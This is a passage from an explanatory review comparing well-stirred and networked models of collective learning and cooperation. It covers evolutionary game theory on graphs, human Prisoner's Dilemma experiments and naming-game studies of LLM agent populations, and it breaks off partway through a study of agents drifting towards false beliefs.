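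This is strong evidence against a general rule that slower communication improves a search. Groups did better when information took fewer steps to cross the network. But every player had exactly three neighbours, so the experiment didn't test a complete network, where each player would see five times as many neighbours at once. Fifteen rounds may also be too few for a slow network to catch up, since even in Lazer and Friedman's model the fast network leads at first.

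People may also copy less readily than simulated agents. A player who explores risks a low score but gives the neighbours something new to copy, so exploring is partly cooperative. *Long-Run Learning in Games of Cooperation* (Mason, Suri and Watts, 2014) examined how behaviour in this game changed with experience. Experienced players were more cooperative early in the game and turned selfish more abruptly near the end. If players keep exploring even when a neighbour is ahead, the group retains a variety of solutions even without a network that spreads them slowly. Mason, Suri and Watts caution that the experiments were not designed to study experience, and that people who choose to play many games may differ from those who play few.

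The best direct test of complete networks gave the opposite result. For *Impact of network structure on collective learning*, Brackbill and Centola (2020) ran a data-science contest with 180 people. In each trial, they randomly assigned people to either a fully connected team or a team with a slower network. The two teams were the same size, either 10 or 20 people, and worked on the same problem. In every trial, the best solution from the team with the slower network was better than the best solution from the fully connected team. Brackbill and Centola also measured the average quality of the solutions of each team's members.

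Brackbill and Centola had only five to eight pairs of teams, with 90 people in each condition and both team sizes in use. If the network made no difference, the slower network would win in every pair by chance with a probability between 1 in 32 and 1 in 256. Mason and Watts had far more groups, but Brackbill and Centola tested the network in dispute. The two experiments contradict each other less directly than their conclusions suggest, because Mason and Watts varied path length while keeping the number of neighbours fixed, whereas Brackbill and Centola gave one team in each pair every possible link.

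Earlier experiments suggested that how well a network performs depends on the problem. In *Propagation of innovations in networked groups*, Mason, Jones and Goldstone (2008) had people guess numbers and showed them their neighbours' guesses and scores. Members of a group tended to converge on similar answers even when another answer was equally good. Rosenstock and colleagues read these experiments as suggesting that sparser networks do better on harder searches, which would fit their own simulations.

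### Copying the best, the majority or nobody

How agents copy each other's solutions can determine whether slow or fast networks do better on the same problem. Barkoczi and Galesic (2016), in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, compared two copying rules. Slow networks did better when agents copied their most successful contact, as in Lazer and Friedman's model, while fast networks did better when agents copied the most common solution among their contacts.

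The likely reason is that copying the majority slows the spread of new solutions. A solution held by one agent can't spread to the whole group in a single round, however many agents see it, because it has to become common in somebody's sample first. Agents therefore explore for longer, and extra links do less damage. Barkoczi and Galesic also found that groups that followed the majority in a small sample did best on complex tasks, while groups that followed the best member did best on simple ones.

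Akçakır and colleagues consider that people may also use their contacts for ideas instead of finished answers. In their model, each agent has one of 100 skills, and each solution on the landscape matches one skill. An agent can see the solutions next to its own and any up to six steps away that match its skill. When it collaborates, it can also see those that match its neighbours' skills.

About 104 solutions lie within range of an agent's own solution but not next to it. On average, an agent working alone therefore sees one of them, an agent with two neighbours on a line sees about three, and an agent on the complete network of 16 sees about 15. Each extra link gives an agent more solutions to move to, so it is less likely to get stuck on a low peak. When agents always collaborated, the complete network beat the line on both the best and the average solution. When they mostly copied, the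 line did better. A group could get much of both benefits on a well-connected network if its members collaborated first and copied later.

Akçakır and colleagues offer this as a way to reconcile Mason and Watts's results with the older theory. It may be part of the explanation, but Mason and Watts's players saw their neighbours' locations and scores, and using those is closer to copying than to borrowing a skill. The players' reluctance to copy too soon seems to explain the results at least as well.

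### Random changes in who listens to whom

In these models and experiments everyone keeps the same neighbours throughout, whereas in a well-stirred system partners change at random. Mudekereza (2025), in *Collective Intelligence in Dynamic Networks*, studies how random change affects a group that learns by averaging. In this process, which economists call DeGroot learning, each agent starts with an estimate of the truth and in every period replaces it with a weighted average of its own and other agents' estimates.

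In the simplest case, two neighbours, Ann and Bob, sometimes meet while out walking. Their beliefs change only when they meet, so if they never met, they would never agree. At each meeting, each gives a weight $\epsilon$ to the other's belief, which multiplies the gap between their beliefs by $1-2\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.1$, ten meetings leave 11% of the original gap. Both move by equal amounts, so their beliefs converge to the midpoint of their starting beliefs.

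Mudekereza's general results rest on three main assumptions:

- Agents average beliefs and do not gather new evidence.
- The starting estimates are independent and right on average, although the results survive some correlation and bias.
- The random process that generates the network keeps the same statistical properties over time. The network in one period may depend on earlier ones, so the theory covers everything between a fixed network and one drawn afresh each time.

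Under these conditions, a growing population learns the truth if and only if the average influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. Even very small amounts of random change often promote consensus and make it more accurate. This helps mainly in sparse networks, where random contacts link agents who would otherwise be isolated. In well-connected networks, random change can slow learning or cause lasting disagreement.

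In a well-stirred population whose members average in pairs, like Ann and Bob, every meeting leaves the mean belief unchanged, so 100 agents with independent estimates end up with a tenth of a typical individual's error. Fast agreement does no harm in this special case, because the agents have all their evidence at the start and averaging doesn't discard any of it. Mudekereza shows that when beliefs evolve with moderate persistence, agreement can come sooner on a network with some memory, where agents keep partners for a while, than on one drawn independently in each period.

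This supports communication in tasks where people pool what they already know, but it doesn't answer Lazer and Friedman or Zollman, whose agents lose new information when they agree too early. The closest thing to a well-stirred version of Zollman's problem is a 1995 model by Glenn Ellison and Drew Fudenberg, in which each agent hears from a new random sample of fixed size in every period. Zollman reports that it leads to the same conclusion about the harm more information can do. Changing partners at random is therefore not enough to prevent early agreement. The number of results each person sees at once also matters, as it did for the robot swarms.

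### Difficulty, copying and the deadline

The network has little effect on accuracy when the problem is easy. If a search has only one peak, or one round of trials is almost enough to identify the better treatment, the well-stirred assumption mainly affects the predicted speed. For a sparse network to do better on a hard problem, early agreement must also stop the group from finding or testing alternatives, as it does when agents copy the best solution they can see or abandon an action that only its users can learn about. If agents instead copy the majority, collaborate or keep experimenting, the better-connected group can do better.

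A sparse network needs enough time to achieve its extra accuracy. With a limit of 100 rounds, Rosenstock and colleagues' complete network of 100 researchers would normally have finished with a better than 99% chance of being right, while the ring would still be far from finished. A short deadline therefore favours many links even on some problems where the ring would eventually be more accurate.

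The well-stirred assumption is riskiest for a small group with a hard problem, plenty of time and a habit of copying whoever is ahead. If the group's real contacts are sparse, a well-stirred model will probably predict that its members agree sooner, and on a worse answer, than they really would. The evidence for this is much stronger from simulations than from studies of people. The most useful next experiment would vary the number of neighbours, the copying rule and the deadline separately on the same problem.

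## Cooperation among repeated neighbours

Exploring in Mason and Watts's search game was partly an act of generosity towards the neighbours. The donation game reduces generosity to two numbers. An agent can pay a cost $c$ to give its partner a larger benefit $b$. Agents who do so are cooperators, and agents who don't are defectors. When two agents meet, each earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
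|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | $b-c$ | $-c$ |
| Defector | $b$ | $0$ |

This is a simple form of the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent's payoff is $c$ higher if it defects, whatever its partner does, yet two cooperators each do better than two defectors.

### Why cooperation dies out in a well-stirred population

Say that a share $x$ of a large well-stirred population cooperates. Agents don't remember past partners or know anyone's reputation, so they treat every partner alike. Cooperators and defectors both meet a cooperator with probability $x$, and their average payoffs are

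$$P_C=bx-c,\qquad P_D=bx.$$

Suppose that successful agents have more offspring, or more imitators, in proportion to how far their payoff exceeds the population's average. Hauert and Szabó (2005), in *Game theory and physics*, give the resulting rate equation, which for these payoffs becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=x(1-x)(P_C-P_D)=-c\,x(1-x).$$

The equation for the spread of news also describes the spread of defection here, with $c$ setting how fast it spreads. If $c=1$, cooperation falls from 99% to 1% in about nine units of time.

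The benefit has cancelled out, so cooperation dies out just as fast if $b$ is a million times $c$. In a well-stirred population, a cooperator's gifts go to cooperators and defectors alike, and the only lasting difference between the two is the cost. For cooperators to earn more on average, they have to meet other cooperators more often than defectors do. If the chance of meeting a cooperator is $q_C$ for a cooperator and $q_D$ for a defector, the condition is

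$$b\,(q_C-q_D)>c.$$

With $b=5$ and $c=1$, the gap has to exceed 20 percentage points. Under the well-stirred assumption it is always zero.

### Clusters on a lattice

On a fixed network, agents copy their neighbours or leave offspring next to themselves, so cooperators tend to end up beside other cooperators even without memory or reputation. Martin Nowak and Robert May showed in 1992 that this clustering can sustain cooperation.

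The agents sit on a square lattice, and each plays against all its neighbours. All agents then update simultaneously, each adopting the strategy of the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours. Nowak's textbook *Evolutionary Dynamics* stresses that nothing in this process is random, so the starting arrangement and the payoffs determine everything that follows.

Nowak and May used a slightly simpler game. Two cooperators earn 1 each, a defector earns $T$ from a cooperator, and all other payoffs are zero. With $T=1.65$ and eight neighbours per agent, a cooperator on a straight border between cooperators and defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 5. A defector on the border has three and scores 4.95, so defectors there switch and the cooperators advance. But a defector at the corner of a block of defectors has five cooperating neighbours and scores 8.25. Even a cooperator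 surrounded by cooperators scores only 8, so defection spreads from the corners.

The lattice can therefore sustain both strategies in constantly changing patterns. *Evolutionary kaleidoscopes*, on Christoph Hauert's tutorial site EvoLudo, likewise describes clusters of cooperators that expand along straight borders but are vulnerable at corners and ragged edges. A well-stirred population with the same payoffs would lose all its cooperators. However, this contest occurs only when $T$ is between 1.6 and 1.67. Below that range, the corner defectors no longer spread, and above it, the cooperators no longer advance along straight borders.

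### Benefit, cost and the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, found a condition that covers many networks at once. Selection favours cooperation if

$$\frac{b}{c}>k,$$

where $k$ is the number of neighbours each agent has. "Favours" has a precise meaning here. If strategies made no difference to survival, a single cooperator among $N-1$ defectors would have a $1/N$ chance that its descendants eventually take over the population. Selection favours cooperation if this chance, the fixation probability, is higher than $1/N$, and if the chance for a single defector among cooperators is lower.

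The rule assumes "death-birth" updating. At each step a random agent dies, and one of its neighbours, chosen with probability proportional to its fitness, fills the gap with its offspring. Fitness is $1-w+w\times\text{payoff}$, where $w$ sets how strongly the game's payoff affects fitness.

A ring shows how this works. Let $b=5$ and $c=1$, and put a block of cooperators next to a block of defectors:

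| Position | Payoff | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator, one place inside its block | $2b-2c$ | 8 |
| Cooperator at the border | $b-2c$ | 3 |
| Defector at the border | $b$ | 5 |
| Defector, one place inside its block | $0$ | 0 |

If the border defector dies, the border cooperator, with a payoff of 3, competes for the empty place with the inner defector, with a payoff of 0. If the border cooperator dies, the inner cooperator, with 8, competes with the border defector, with 5. In both cases the cooperator is ahead by 3, or by $b-2c$ in general, so the block of cooperators tends to grow if $b/c>2$. This is the general rule $b/c>k$, since $k=2$ on a ring.

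On other networks the groups break up into complicated shapes, and Ohtsuki and colleagues used an approximation that tracks pairs of neighbours. When $w$ is small, the chance that a cooperator's neighbour also cooperates settles at

$$q_C=x+\frac{1-x}{k-1},\qquad\text{with}\qquad q_C-q_D=\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

When each agent has four neighbours and 10% of the population cooperates, 40% of a cooperator's neighbours cooperate, compared with 7% of a defector's. Under the well-stirred assumption, both figures would be 10%.

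Now let a cooperator and a defector compete for an empty site. Each has $k-1$ neighbours besides the contested site, and the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them. It therefore receives one extra benefit $b$ and has paid $c$ to each of its $k$ neighbours, which puts it ahead by $b-ck$. (Whoever occupied the empty site treated both competitors the same, so its contribution cancels out.)

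With $b=5$ and $c=1$, the difference is $+1$ for $k=4$ and $-1$ for $k=6$, so selection favours cooperation on the network with four neighbours and opposes it on the one with six. The complete network needs a separate calculation because the rule assumes that $N$ is much larger than $k$. In a complete network of 1,000 agents, a cooperator loses 1 for each of its 999 partners. It also receives 5 less in benefits than a defector, because it can't be its own partner and so has one fewer cooperating partner. Its total payoff is therefore $5+999=1{,}004$ lower than a defector's, and a larger benefit would widen the gap.

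The advantage for $k=4$ is real but small. Putting the donation game into Ohtsuki and colleagues' general formula gives a fixation probability of approximately

$$\frac{1}{N}+\frac{w}{2}\,(b-ck).$$

For 1,000 agents and $w=0.0001$, a single cooperator's chance of taking over the population is 0.105% with four neighbours and 0.095% with six, compared with 0.1% under pure chance. The rule predicts whether selection favours cooperation, but a single cooperator will nearly always disappear even when it does.

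### What the rule assumes

Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the rule for weak selection (a small $w$), a population much larger than $k$, and a network where every agent has the same number of neighbours. In simulations with 100 and 500 agents, a ratio above $k$ was necessary but not always quite sufficient, and the results matched the rule more closely in the larger population. The rule also worked fairly well on networks where agents had different numbers of neighbours, with $k$ as the average number, though less well on scale-free networks.

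If links differ in strength, counting them equally overstates $k$. Ohtsuki and colleagues suggest that people with many acquaintances but only a few close ties may have a small effective $k$. In *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs*, Allen, Lippner and Nowak (2019) later defined an "effective degree" that replaces $k$ for a large class of weighted networks.

Strong selection can raise the threshold greatly. Hauert and Szabó simulated a square lattice in which an agent compares itself with one random neighbour and copies it with a probability that depends on the difference in their payoffs. They scaled the payoffs so that mutual cooperation earned 1 per neighbour, and an agent was almost certain to copy a neighbour whose payoff was higher by that amount. Cooperators survived only if $c/(b-c)$ was below about 0.021, so $b$ had to be at least roughly 48 times $c$, although each agent had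 only four neighbours. Their pair approximation gave a threshold of only 4.4 times $c$.

Cooperators did better in these simulations when each agent's four neighbours came from the whole population instead of the adjacent sites, as long as those neighbours stayed the same. In the learning models of Crosscombe and Lawry and of Reina and colleagues, by contrast, random rewiring made groups on a ring less accurate. Keeping the same partners and having nearby partners are different departures from the well-stirred assumption, and a model of cooperation may need only lasting partners.

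### The same network with a different updating rule

Birth-death updating reverses the order of events. An agent reproduces with a probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring replaces a random neighbour. On the ring above, the border now moves only when one of the two agents beside it reproduces. The cooperator there has a payoff of 3 and the defector has 5, a difference of $2c$ whatever the benefit, so defection tends to spread.

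The same happens on any regular network. The border cooperator still has one more cooperator among its other neighbours than the defector does, but the defector also has the border cooperator as a neighbour. Both therefore receive the same number of gifts on average, but only the cooperator lowers its own payoff by giving. *Fixation Probabilities for Any Configuration of Two Strategies on Regular Graphs* (Chen, McAvoy and Nowak, 2016) extends the result from a single mutant to every starting arrangement. Under weak selection, birth-death updating never favours cooperation on a regular network.

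Cooperators are just as clustered under birth-death updating, which doesn't favour cooperation, so clustering alone isn't enough. With $k=4$, $b=5$ and $c=1$, the share of neighbours who cooperate is 33 percentage points higher for cooperators than for defectors. The average cooperator earns more than the average defector whenever this gap exceeds 20 points. But the highest-earning cooperators are deep inside their clusters, where their offspring replace other cooperators. Under death-birth updating, an inner cooperator can compete for a place at the border when a neighbour there dies.

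Ohtsuki and colleagues also analyse "imitation" updating, in which a random agent either keeps its strategy or copies a neighbour's, with probabilities proportional to fitness. Because the agent's own payoff now counts, defectors at the border are more likely to keep their strategy, and the condition for cooperation becomes $b/c>k+2$. With $b=5$ and $c=1$, cooperation still has the advantage on a ring but loses it on a network where each agent has four neighbours.

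| Updating rule | Condition for cooperation | $b=5$, $c=1$, $k=4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | $b/c>k$ | Favoured |
| Imitation | $b/c>k+2$ | Opposed |
| Birth-death | None | Opposed |

In a well-stirred population, by contrast, the three rules give almost the same result, so a modeller who assumes good mixing doesn't need to specify exactly how strategies spread. When the same agents are placed on a network, the choice of rule determines the outcome, and for many real populations nobody knows which rule is closest.

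### The snowdrift game

The lattice can also make cooperation rarer, for example in the snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift. If at least one of them shovels, both can drive home, which is worth $b$ to each. Shovelling reduces a driver's payoff by $c$, or by $c/2$ each if they share the work. A driver whose partner refuses to shovel gets $b-c$ by shovelling alone, which is better than staying stuck and getting nothing. The ranking of the payoffs is otherwise the same as in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

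In a well-stirred population, cooperators then earn $b-c+cx/2$ on average and defectors earn $bx$. The rarer strategy does better, so the population settles where the two are equal:

$$x^*=\frac{b-c}{b-c/2}.$$

With $b=5$ and $c=1$, 89% of agents cooperate, and with $c=4$ a third still do.

Hauert and Michael Doebeli reported in 2004 that spatial structure often inhibits cooperation in the snowdrift game, although many researchers had expected a lattice to increase it, as it can in the Prisoner's Dilemma. EvoLudo also describes a general reduction in the share of cooperators compared with well-mixed populations. The likely reason is that each player does best by choosing the opposite of their partner's move. Cooperators therefore grow in thin filaments rather than compact clusters, which exposes them to defectors on many sides. If shovelling takes enough effort, they can die out on a lattice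 even though some would survive in a well-stirred population.

The well-stirred assumption underestimates cooperation in the donation game on a network with few neighbours per agent and death-birth updating, but often overestimates it in the snowdrift game on a lattice.

### When the network makes no difference

For mutants whose advantage doesn't depend on their neighbours, the well-stirred prediction can be exactly right on networks that look nothing like a complete one. Lieberman, Hauert and Nowak, in *Evolutionary Dynamics on Graphs* (2005), consider a mutant with constant fitness $r$ in a population where everyone else has fitness 1. Reproduction follows the birth-death rule. On the complete network this is the Moran process, a standard model in genetics, and the mutant's descendants take over with probability

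$$\rho=\frac{1-1/r}{1-1/r^N}.$$

For $r=1.1$ and $N=100$, the numerator is 0.0909 and the denominator differs from 1 by less than 0.0001, so $\rho$ is about 0.091. A mutant with a 10% advantage is about nine times as likely to take over as a neutral one, but it still fails more than 90% of the time.

To apply the formula to other networks, Lieberman and colleagues define an agent's "temperature" as the sum of the chances that each neighbour's offspring replaces it. Agents with a high temperature are replaced often. By the isothermal theorem, a network has the fixation probability $\rho$ for every $r$ if and only if all its agents have the same temperature.

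If every agent has $k$ neighbours and places offspring on them at random, each neighbour contributes $1/k$ to an agent's temperature, so every temperature is 1. The ring, the square lattice and the connected random network with equal degrees therefore all give 9.1%, the same as the complete network. This is because, on every link between a mutant and an ordinary agent, the mutant is $r$ times as likely to replace its neighbour as to be replaced by it. Su and colleagues' guarantee for best-option learning holds for the same reason.

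Networks with unequal temperatures can help or hinder the mutant:

| Network of 100 agents | Chance of takeover, $r=1.1$ |
|---|---|
| Complete network, or any connected network with equal degrees | 9.1% |
| Star, with one agent linked to all the others | about 17% |
| One-way line, where offspring always go one place to the right | 1% |

On the one-way line, only the agent at the far left can have descendants everywhere, so a mutant's fitness doesn't affect its chance of taking over. The star roughly squares the mutant's relative fitness, so a fitness of 1.1 has the effect of 1.21.

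A takeover, like the spread of news, is much slower on a ring than on the complete network. The theorem does not cover how long a takeover takes.

The isothermal theorem doesn't cover games either. Lieberman and colleagues describe a one-way ring, where each agent's offspring replaces the next agent clockwise. All temperatures are equal, so a mutant with constant fitness does exactly as well as in a well-stirred population. But if the agents play the donation game and each gets its payoff from a single neighbour, the result depends on which neighbour that is. If it is the neighbour behind, the leading cooperator in a group earns $b-c$, while the defector just behind the group earns nothing, and cooperation tends to spread. If it is the neighbour in front, the leading cooperator earns $-c$ and the defector behind the group earns $b$, so defection wins. A structure that doesn't affect a mutant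 with constant fitness can therefore still affect how behaviour evolves.

### Twelve hundred pupils on two networks

The theory concerns agents with fixed strategies who reproduce or copy. People can remember what their neighbours did and respond to it, so experiments are needed to test whether the same conditions apply to them.

The largest of these experiments found that a fixed network did not increase cooperation. In *Heterogeneous networks do not promote cooperation when humans play a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2012), Gracia-Lázaro, Ferrer and colleagues had 1,229 pupils from 42 schools in Aragón, Spain, play simultaneously online. They placed 625 pupils on a square lattice, where each had four neighbours, and 604 on an uneven network, where each had between two and 16. In each round, a pupil made one choice that applied to all neighbours. Mutual cooperation paid 7 units, defecting against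 a cooperator paid 10, and anything else paid nothing.

Cooperation fell quickly from about 60% to 40% and then slowly to about 30%, with nearly identical curves on the two networks. After 51 rounds, the pupils played 59 more in which the computer gave them new random neighbours each round, much like the reshuffled network that is equivalent to a well-stirred population. Cooperation in this second part started at roughly the level where the first had ended.

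Pupils who had cooperated in the previous round were more likely to do so again if many of their neighbours had cooperated too. Those who had defected showed no such tendency, and if anything took advantage of cooperative neighbours. Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues call this "moody conditional cooperation". They found no sign that pupils copied neighbours who earned more, even though the screen displayed those earnings. *Human behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma experiments suppresses network reciprocity* (2012), a theoretical paper from the same group, had predicted that people who behave like this will cooperate equally often on any network and in a well-mixed population.

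This is strong evidence that the shape of the two networks hardly mattered. It is weaker evidence about the effect of fixed neighbours, because the same pupils played with changing neighbours only after 51 rounds of declining cooperation. Many had probably given up on cooperating by then, and fresh players might have behaved differently.

### Rings that sustain cooperation

Rand, Nowak and colleagues (2014), in *Static network structure can stabilize human cooperation*, tested the rule $b/c>k$ directly. They first had 109 students at Yale play 50 rounds on small rings, where each student had two neighbours and the benefit of cooperation was six times its cost. In seven sessions the students kept their positions, and in six the computer reshuffled them before every round. Cooperation stayed high with fixed neighbours but declined with changing ones. The difference over the second half of the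 game was narrowly statistically significant ($p=0.039$).

Rand and colleagues then recruited 1,163 people online for 15-round games, in groups of about 24. They tried every combination of two, four or six neighbours with a benefit of two, four or six times the cost per neighbour, and ran four sessions of each. In the three combinations where $b/c$ exceeded $k$, cooperation levelled off in the second half. In the other six, including the three where $b/c$ equalled $k$, it kept falling, and it was significantly lower by the final round ($p=0.002$).

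Clusters of cooperators formed only when the ratio exceeded $k$, and defectors then no longer earned significantly more than cooperators. When Rand and colleagues reshuffled the neighbours in these three combinations, cooperation declined again. People had as many neighbours in each round as before but could no longer keep the same ones.

Rand and colleagues argue that most earlier experiments found no effect because their benefits were too small. To compare other versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the donation game, they use a generalised ratio. If $R$ is the payoff for mutual cooperation, $T$ for defecting against a cooperator, $S$ for cooperating with a defector and $P$ for mutual defection, it is

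$$Q^*=\frac{P+S-R-T}{R+S-P-T}.$$

This ratio equals $b/c$ in the donation game. By their calculation, it was 3 in a 2010 lattice experiment by Arne Traulsen and colleagues, where players had four neighbours. In *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, Suri and Watts (2011) had groups of 24 contribute to their neighbours on five kinds of network and found no significant differences between the networks. Players had five neighbours, and the ratio was 2.67. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012) analysed 400 players on lattices, with fixed neighbours in 15 groups and changing neighbours in ten. They concluded that the fixed lattice did not promote cooperation.

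### Why the experiments disagree

A low benefit can't explain the result in Aragón. The pupils' payoffs give $Q^*=17/3$, or about 5.67, which is higher than both the four neighbours per pupil on the lattice and the average of 3.13 on the uneven network. By the rule, cooperation should have done well on both networks.

Rand and colleagues point out that each network was run only once, so the 1,229 pupils provide just two independent observations. They also suspect that teenagers experimented more than older players would, which matters because a single unprovoked defection can break up a cluster of cooperators. In the online games with $b/c>k$, a cooperator surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 5.1% of the time. Rand and colleagues calculate that at this rate $b/c$ has to exceed 4.99, rather than 4, in a network with four neighbours. The pupils' ratio of 5.67 is only a little higher,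 and a somewhat higher rate of experimenting could have raised the threshold above it.

The choice of updating rule is another possible reason. Under imitation updating, the threshold for four neighbours is 6, and 5.67 falls just short. But two of Rand and colleagues' three successful combinations only equal the corresponding threshold, so this is at best part of the explanation. Every version of the theory also assumes that players imitate successful neighbours, which the pupils didn't seem to do.

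It is unclear whether Rand and colleagues' players copied their neighbours. Fixed neighbours can reward and punish each other, which could sustain cooperation without copying. Rand and colleagues reply that neighbours were also fixed in the six combinations of benefit and number of neighbours where cooperation declined. Repeated interaction is therefore not enough on its own, but reciprocity may work better when the benefit is large and each player has few neighbours.

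They also offer a simpler reason why $b/c>k$ might matter to people. A cooperator pays $ck$ in each round and receives $b$ from every neighbour who cooperates, so one cooperating neighbour is enough for a net gain if $b$ exceeds $ck$. In the online game with four neighbours, cooperating cost 40 points. With a benefit of 60, a player with one cooperating neighbour gained 20 points, and with a benefit of 40, that player broke even. People who keep cooperating as long as they don't lose by it would follow the rule without comparing themselves with others.

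## Populations of AI agents

The players in Rand and colleagues' experiments knew that they had neighbours and could remember what those neighbours had done. The agents in the best-known experiment on groups of language models (the software behind chatbots) had no such knowledge. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, told each agent that it was playing 100 rounds with "Player 2", but the program drew two agents at random from the population for every interaction, so the population was well stirred by construction.

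### A naming game with random partners

The agents played a naming game, in which two agents each pick a name from a list without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. All agents in a population were copies of one model, and each remembered only its last five interactions. The standard setting had 24 agents and used ten letters as the names. Ashery and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1.

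Every population settled on one letter, although the rules don't reward agreement across the whole population. Populations of three of the models reached consensus within about 15 population rounds (in one round, each agent plays at least once on average), and Llama 2 populations took longer. Populations of 200 Llama 3 agents also reached consensus, in a similar number of rounds.

Since the prompt doesn't identify partners, an agent's choice depends only on its memory. With two names and five remembered interactions there are 1,365 possible memories, and Passaro and colleagues write a rate equation for the share $x_k$ of agents with each one:

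$$\frac{d}{dt}x_k=2\left(\sum_{i,j}p_{ij\to k}\,x_ix_j-x_k\right).$$

Here $p_{ij\to k}$ is the chance that an agent with memory $i$ has memory $k$ after playing an agent with memory $j$. The product $x_ix_j$ again follows from the well-stirred assumption, and the factor of 2 comes from counting $N$ meetings as one unit of time.

### Biased groups of unbiased agents

A population can favour one name even if its members start out neutral. Given the letters Q and M and an empty memory, Llama 3.1 picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from chance. But all 40 populations settled on M.

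The bias comes from how the model responds to past interactions. After a match, an agent nearly always repeats the winning name, and after a mismatch it nearly always switches to its partner's. After two mismatches, however, agents favour M. An agent that played M and then Q goes back to M 85% of the time, whereas one that played Q and then M goes back to Q only 45% of the time. By the third interaction, agents pick M about 56% of the time, and each further success with M makes them more likely to pick it again. Llama 3 also chose M in all 40 runs, and Llama 2 did in 36. Claude chose it in 26 of 40, which could easily be chance.

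Random pairing determines how often each memory occurs, but it doesn't affect an agent's first choice or its response to a given memory. Suppose two Llama 3.1 agents play Q and M at their first meeting and then have to keep playing each other. Both usually switch, so they have a 95% chance of mismatching again. If each had instead met a new partner that had also played once, the chance would have been about 50%. Results about whole populations, such as the time to consensus and the strength of the collective bias, may therefore change when partners are fixed.

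Ashery and colleagues also measured how many committed agents, which always play the rival name, are needed to overturn an established convention. The "strong" name is the one a population tends to choose by itself.

| Model | Agents | Needed to overturn the strong name | Needed to overturn the weak name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
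| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The threshold of zero means that Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak name without any committed agents present. These thresholds come from ten runs per setting (three runs for Llama 3, whose agents remembered only three interactions). They also depend on the assumption that every agent is equally exposed to the committed group. If five of 24 agents are committed, each of the others meets a committed agent in 22% of its interactions. On a fixed network, some agents might have mostly committed neighbours and others none.

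A follow-up by Flint and colleagues, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), replaced the running models with tables of their choice probabilities, which made it practical to simulate much larger populations. As *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) summarises the results, chance can decide which word wins in a small population, but above a certain size every population that reaches consensus picks the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. Below that size, a rate equation that omits random fluctuations can't predict the winner.

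### The same agents with fixed neighbours

Passaro and colleagues applied Flint's tables for four models to networks, using eleven pairs of words. They compared how quickly the agents agreed, which word won and how many committed agents were needed to overturn that word. One pair reached consensus only when agents had fixed neighbours.

Agents usually took longer to reach consensus on sparse networks. Among 10,000 agents using the choices of QwQ-32B, consensus took between 1.3 and 12.2 times as long on a random network where each agent had four neighbours as on the complete network. With 16 neighbours it took at most 1.8 times as long, and with 256 at most 1.05 times. GPT-4o and Phi-4 showed the same trend. Llama 3.1 didn't, and for three of its word pairs, sparser networks reached consensus faster.

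The winning word rarely depended on the network. In 42 combinations of model and word pair, every run on every network reached consensus, and in 40 of these the same word won most runs on every network. The two exceptions involved GPT-4o. In one, "tall" beat "short" in at least 99.5% of runs on the complete network, while "short" won at least 94.5% on the random network with four neighbours. The reversals became clearer in larger populations, so small population size doesn't explain them.

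The committed minority needed to overturn a convention was often smaller on the sparse network. These are medians over the word pairs for 10,000 agents, with the committed ones placed at random:

| Model | Strong word, complete network | Strong word, four neighbours | Weak word, complete network | Weak word, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
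| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

A well-stirred model would overestimate the stability of most of these conventions, by more than a factor of two for Phi-4, but underestimate the stability of Llama 3.1's strong words. The position of the committed agents, which a well-stirred model leaves out, mattered even more on a network where a few agents had many links. The median threshold was 2.6% when the committed agents held the best-connected positions, 16% when they were scattered at random and 35% when they had the fewest links.

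All of this assumes that an agent's choices depend on its last five interactions and not on whom it played. An agent that could recognise its four neighbours might keep a separate record for each and use different names with different neighbours.

### Local agreement and global agreement

In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) ran the naming game with copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash as the agents. They used the eight 16-agent networks from Mason and Watts's search experiments, in which each agent has three neighbours, and gave the agents memories of two, five or ten interactions. They ran each combination of network and memory length 18 times, for 432 runs in all.

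By the end, between 85% and nearly 100% of meetings produced a match on average, yet several names often survived. On a sparse network, a high match rate doesn't mean that the whole population has agreed on a name. If eight agents use one name, eight use another, and only two of the 24 links join the two groups, 92% of meetings produce a match, compared with 47% in a well-stirred population with the same split.

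More names survived on the networks with tight clusters and long paths, and longer memories increased the number further. On the networks with short paths, the rate of matching fell from 99.6% with a memory of two to 85.2% with a memory of ten. Agents that linked different clusters did worse than others in the same network, presumably because their neighbours used conflicting names. The study shows that the arrangement of three links per agent matters, but it had no complete network, so it can't show how far any of these populations was from a well-stirred one.

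### Groups that drift towards false beliefs

The network seems to matter much less when agents discuss whether a claim is true. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), Dhayalkar tested populations of 12 agents on complete, ring, star and small-world networks. Each agent held a degree of belief between 0 and 1 and revised it over eight rounds after reading one neighbour's belief. Dhayalkar ran 80 populations for each of eight small models, covering one true claim, two false ones and one with no settled answer.

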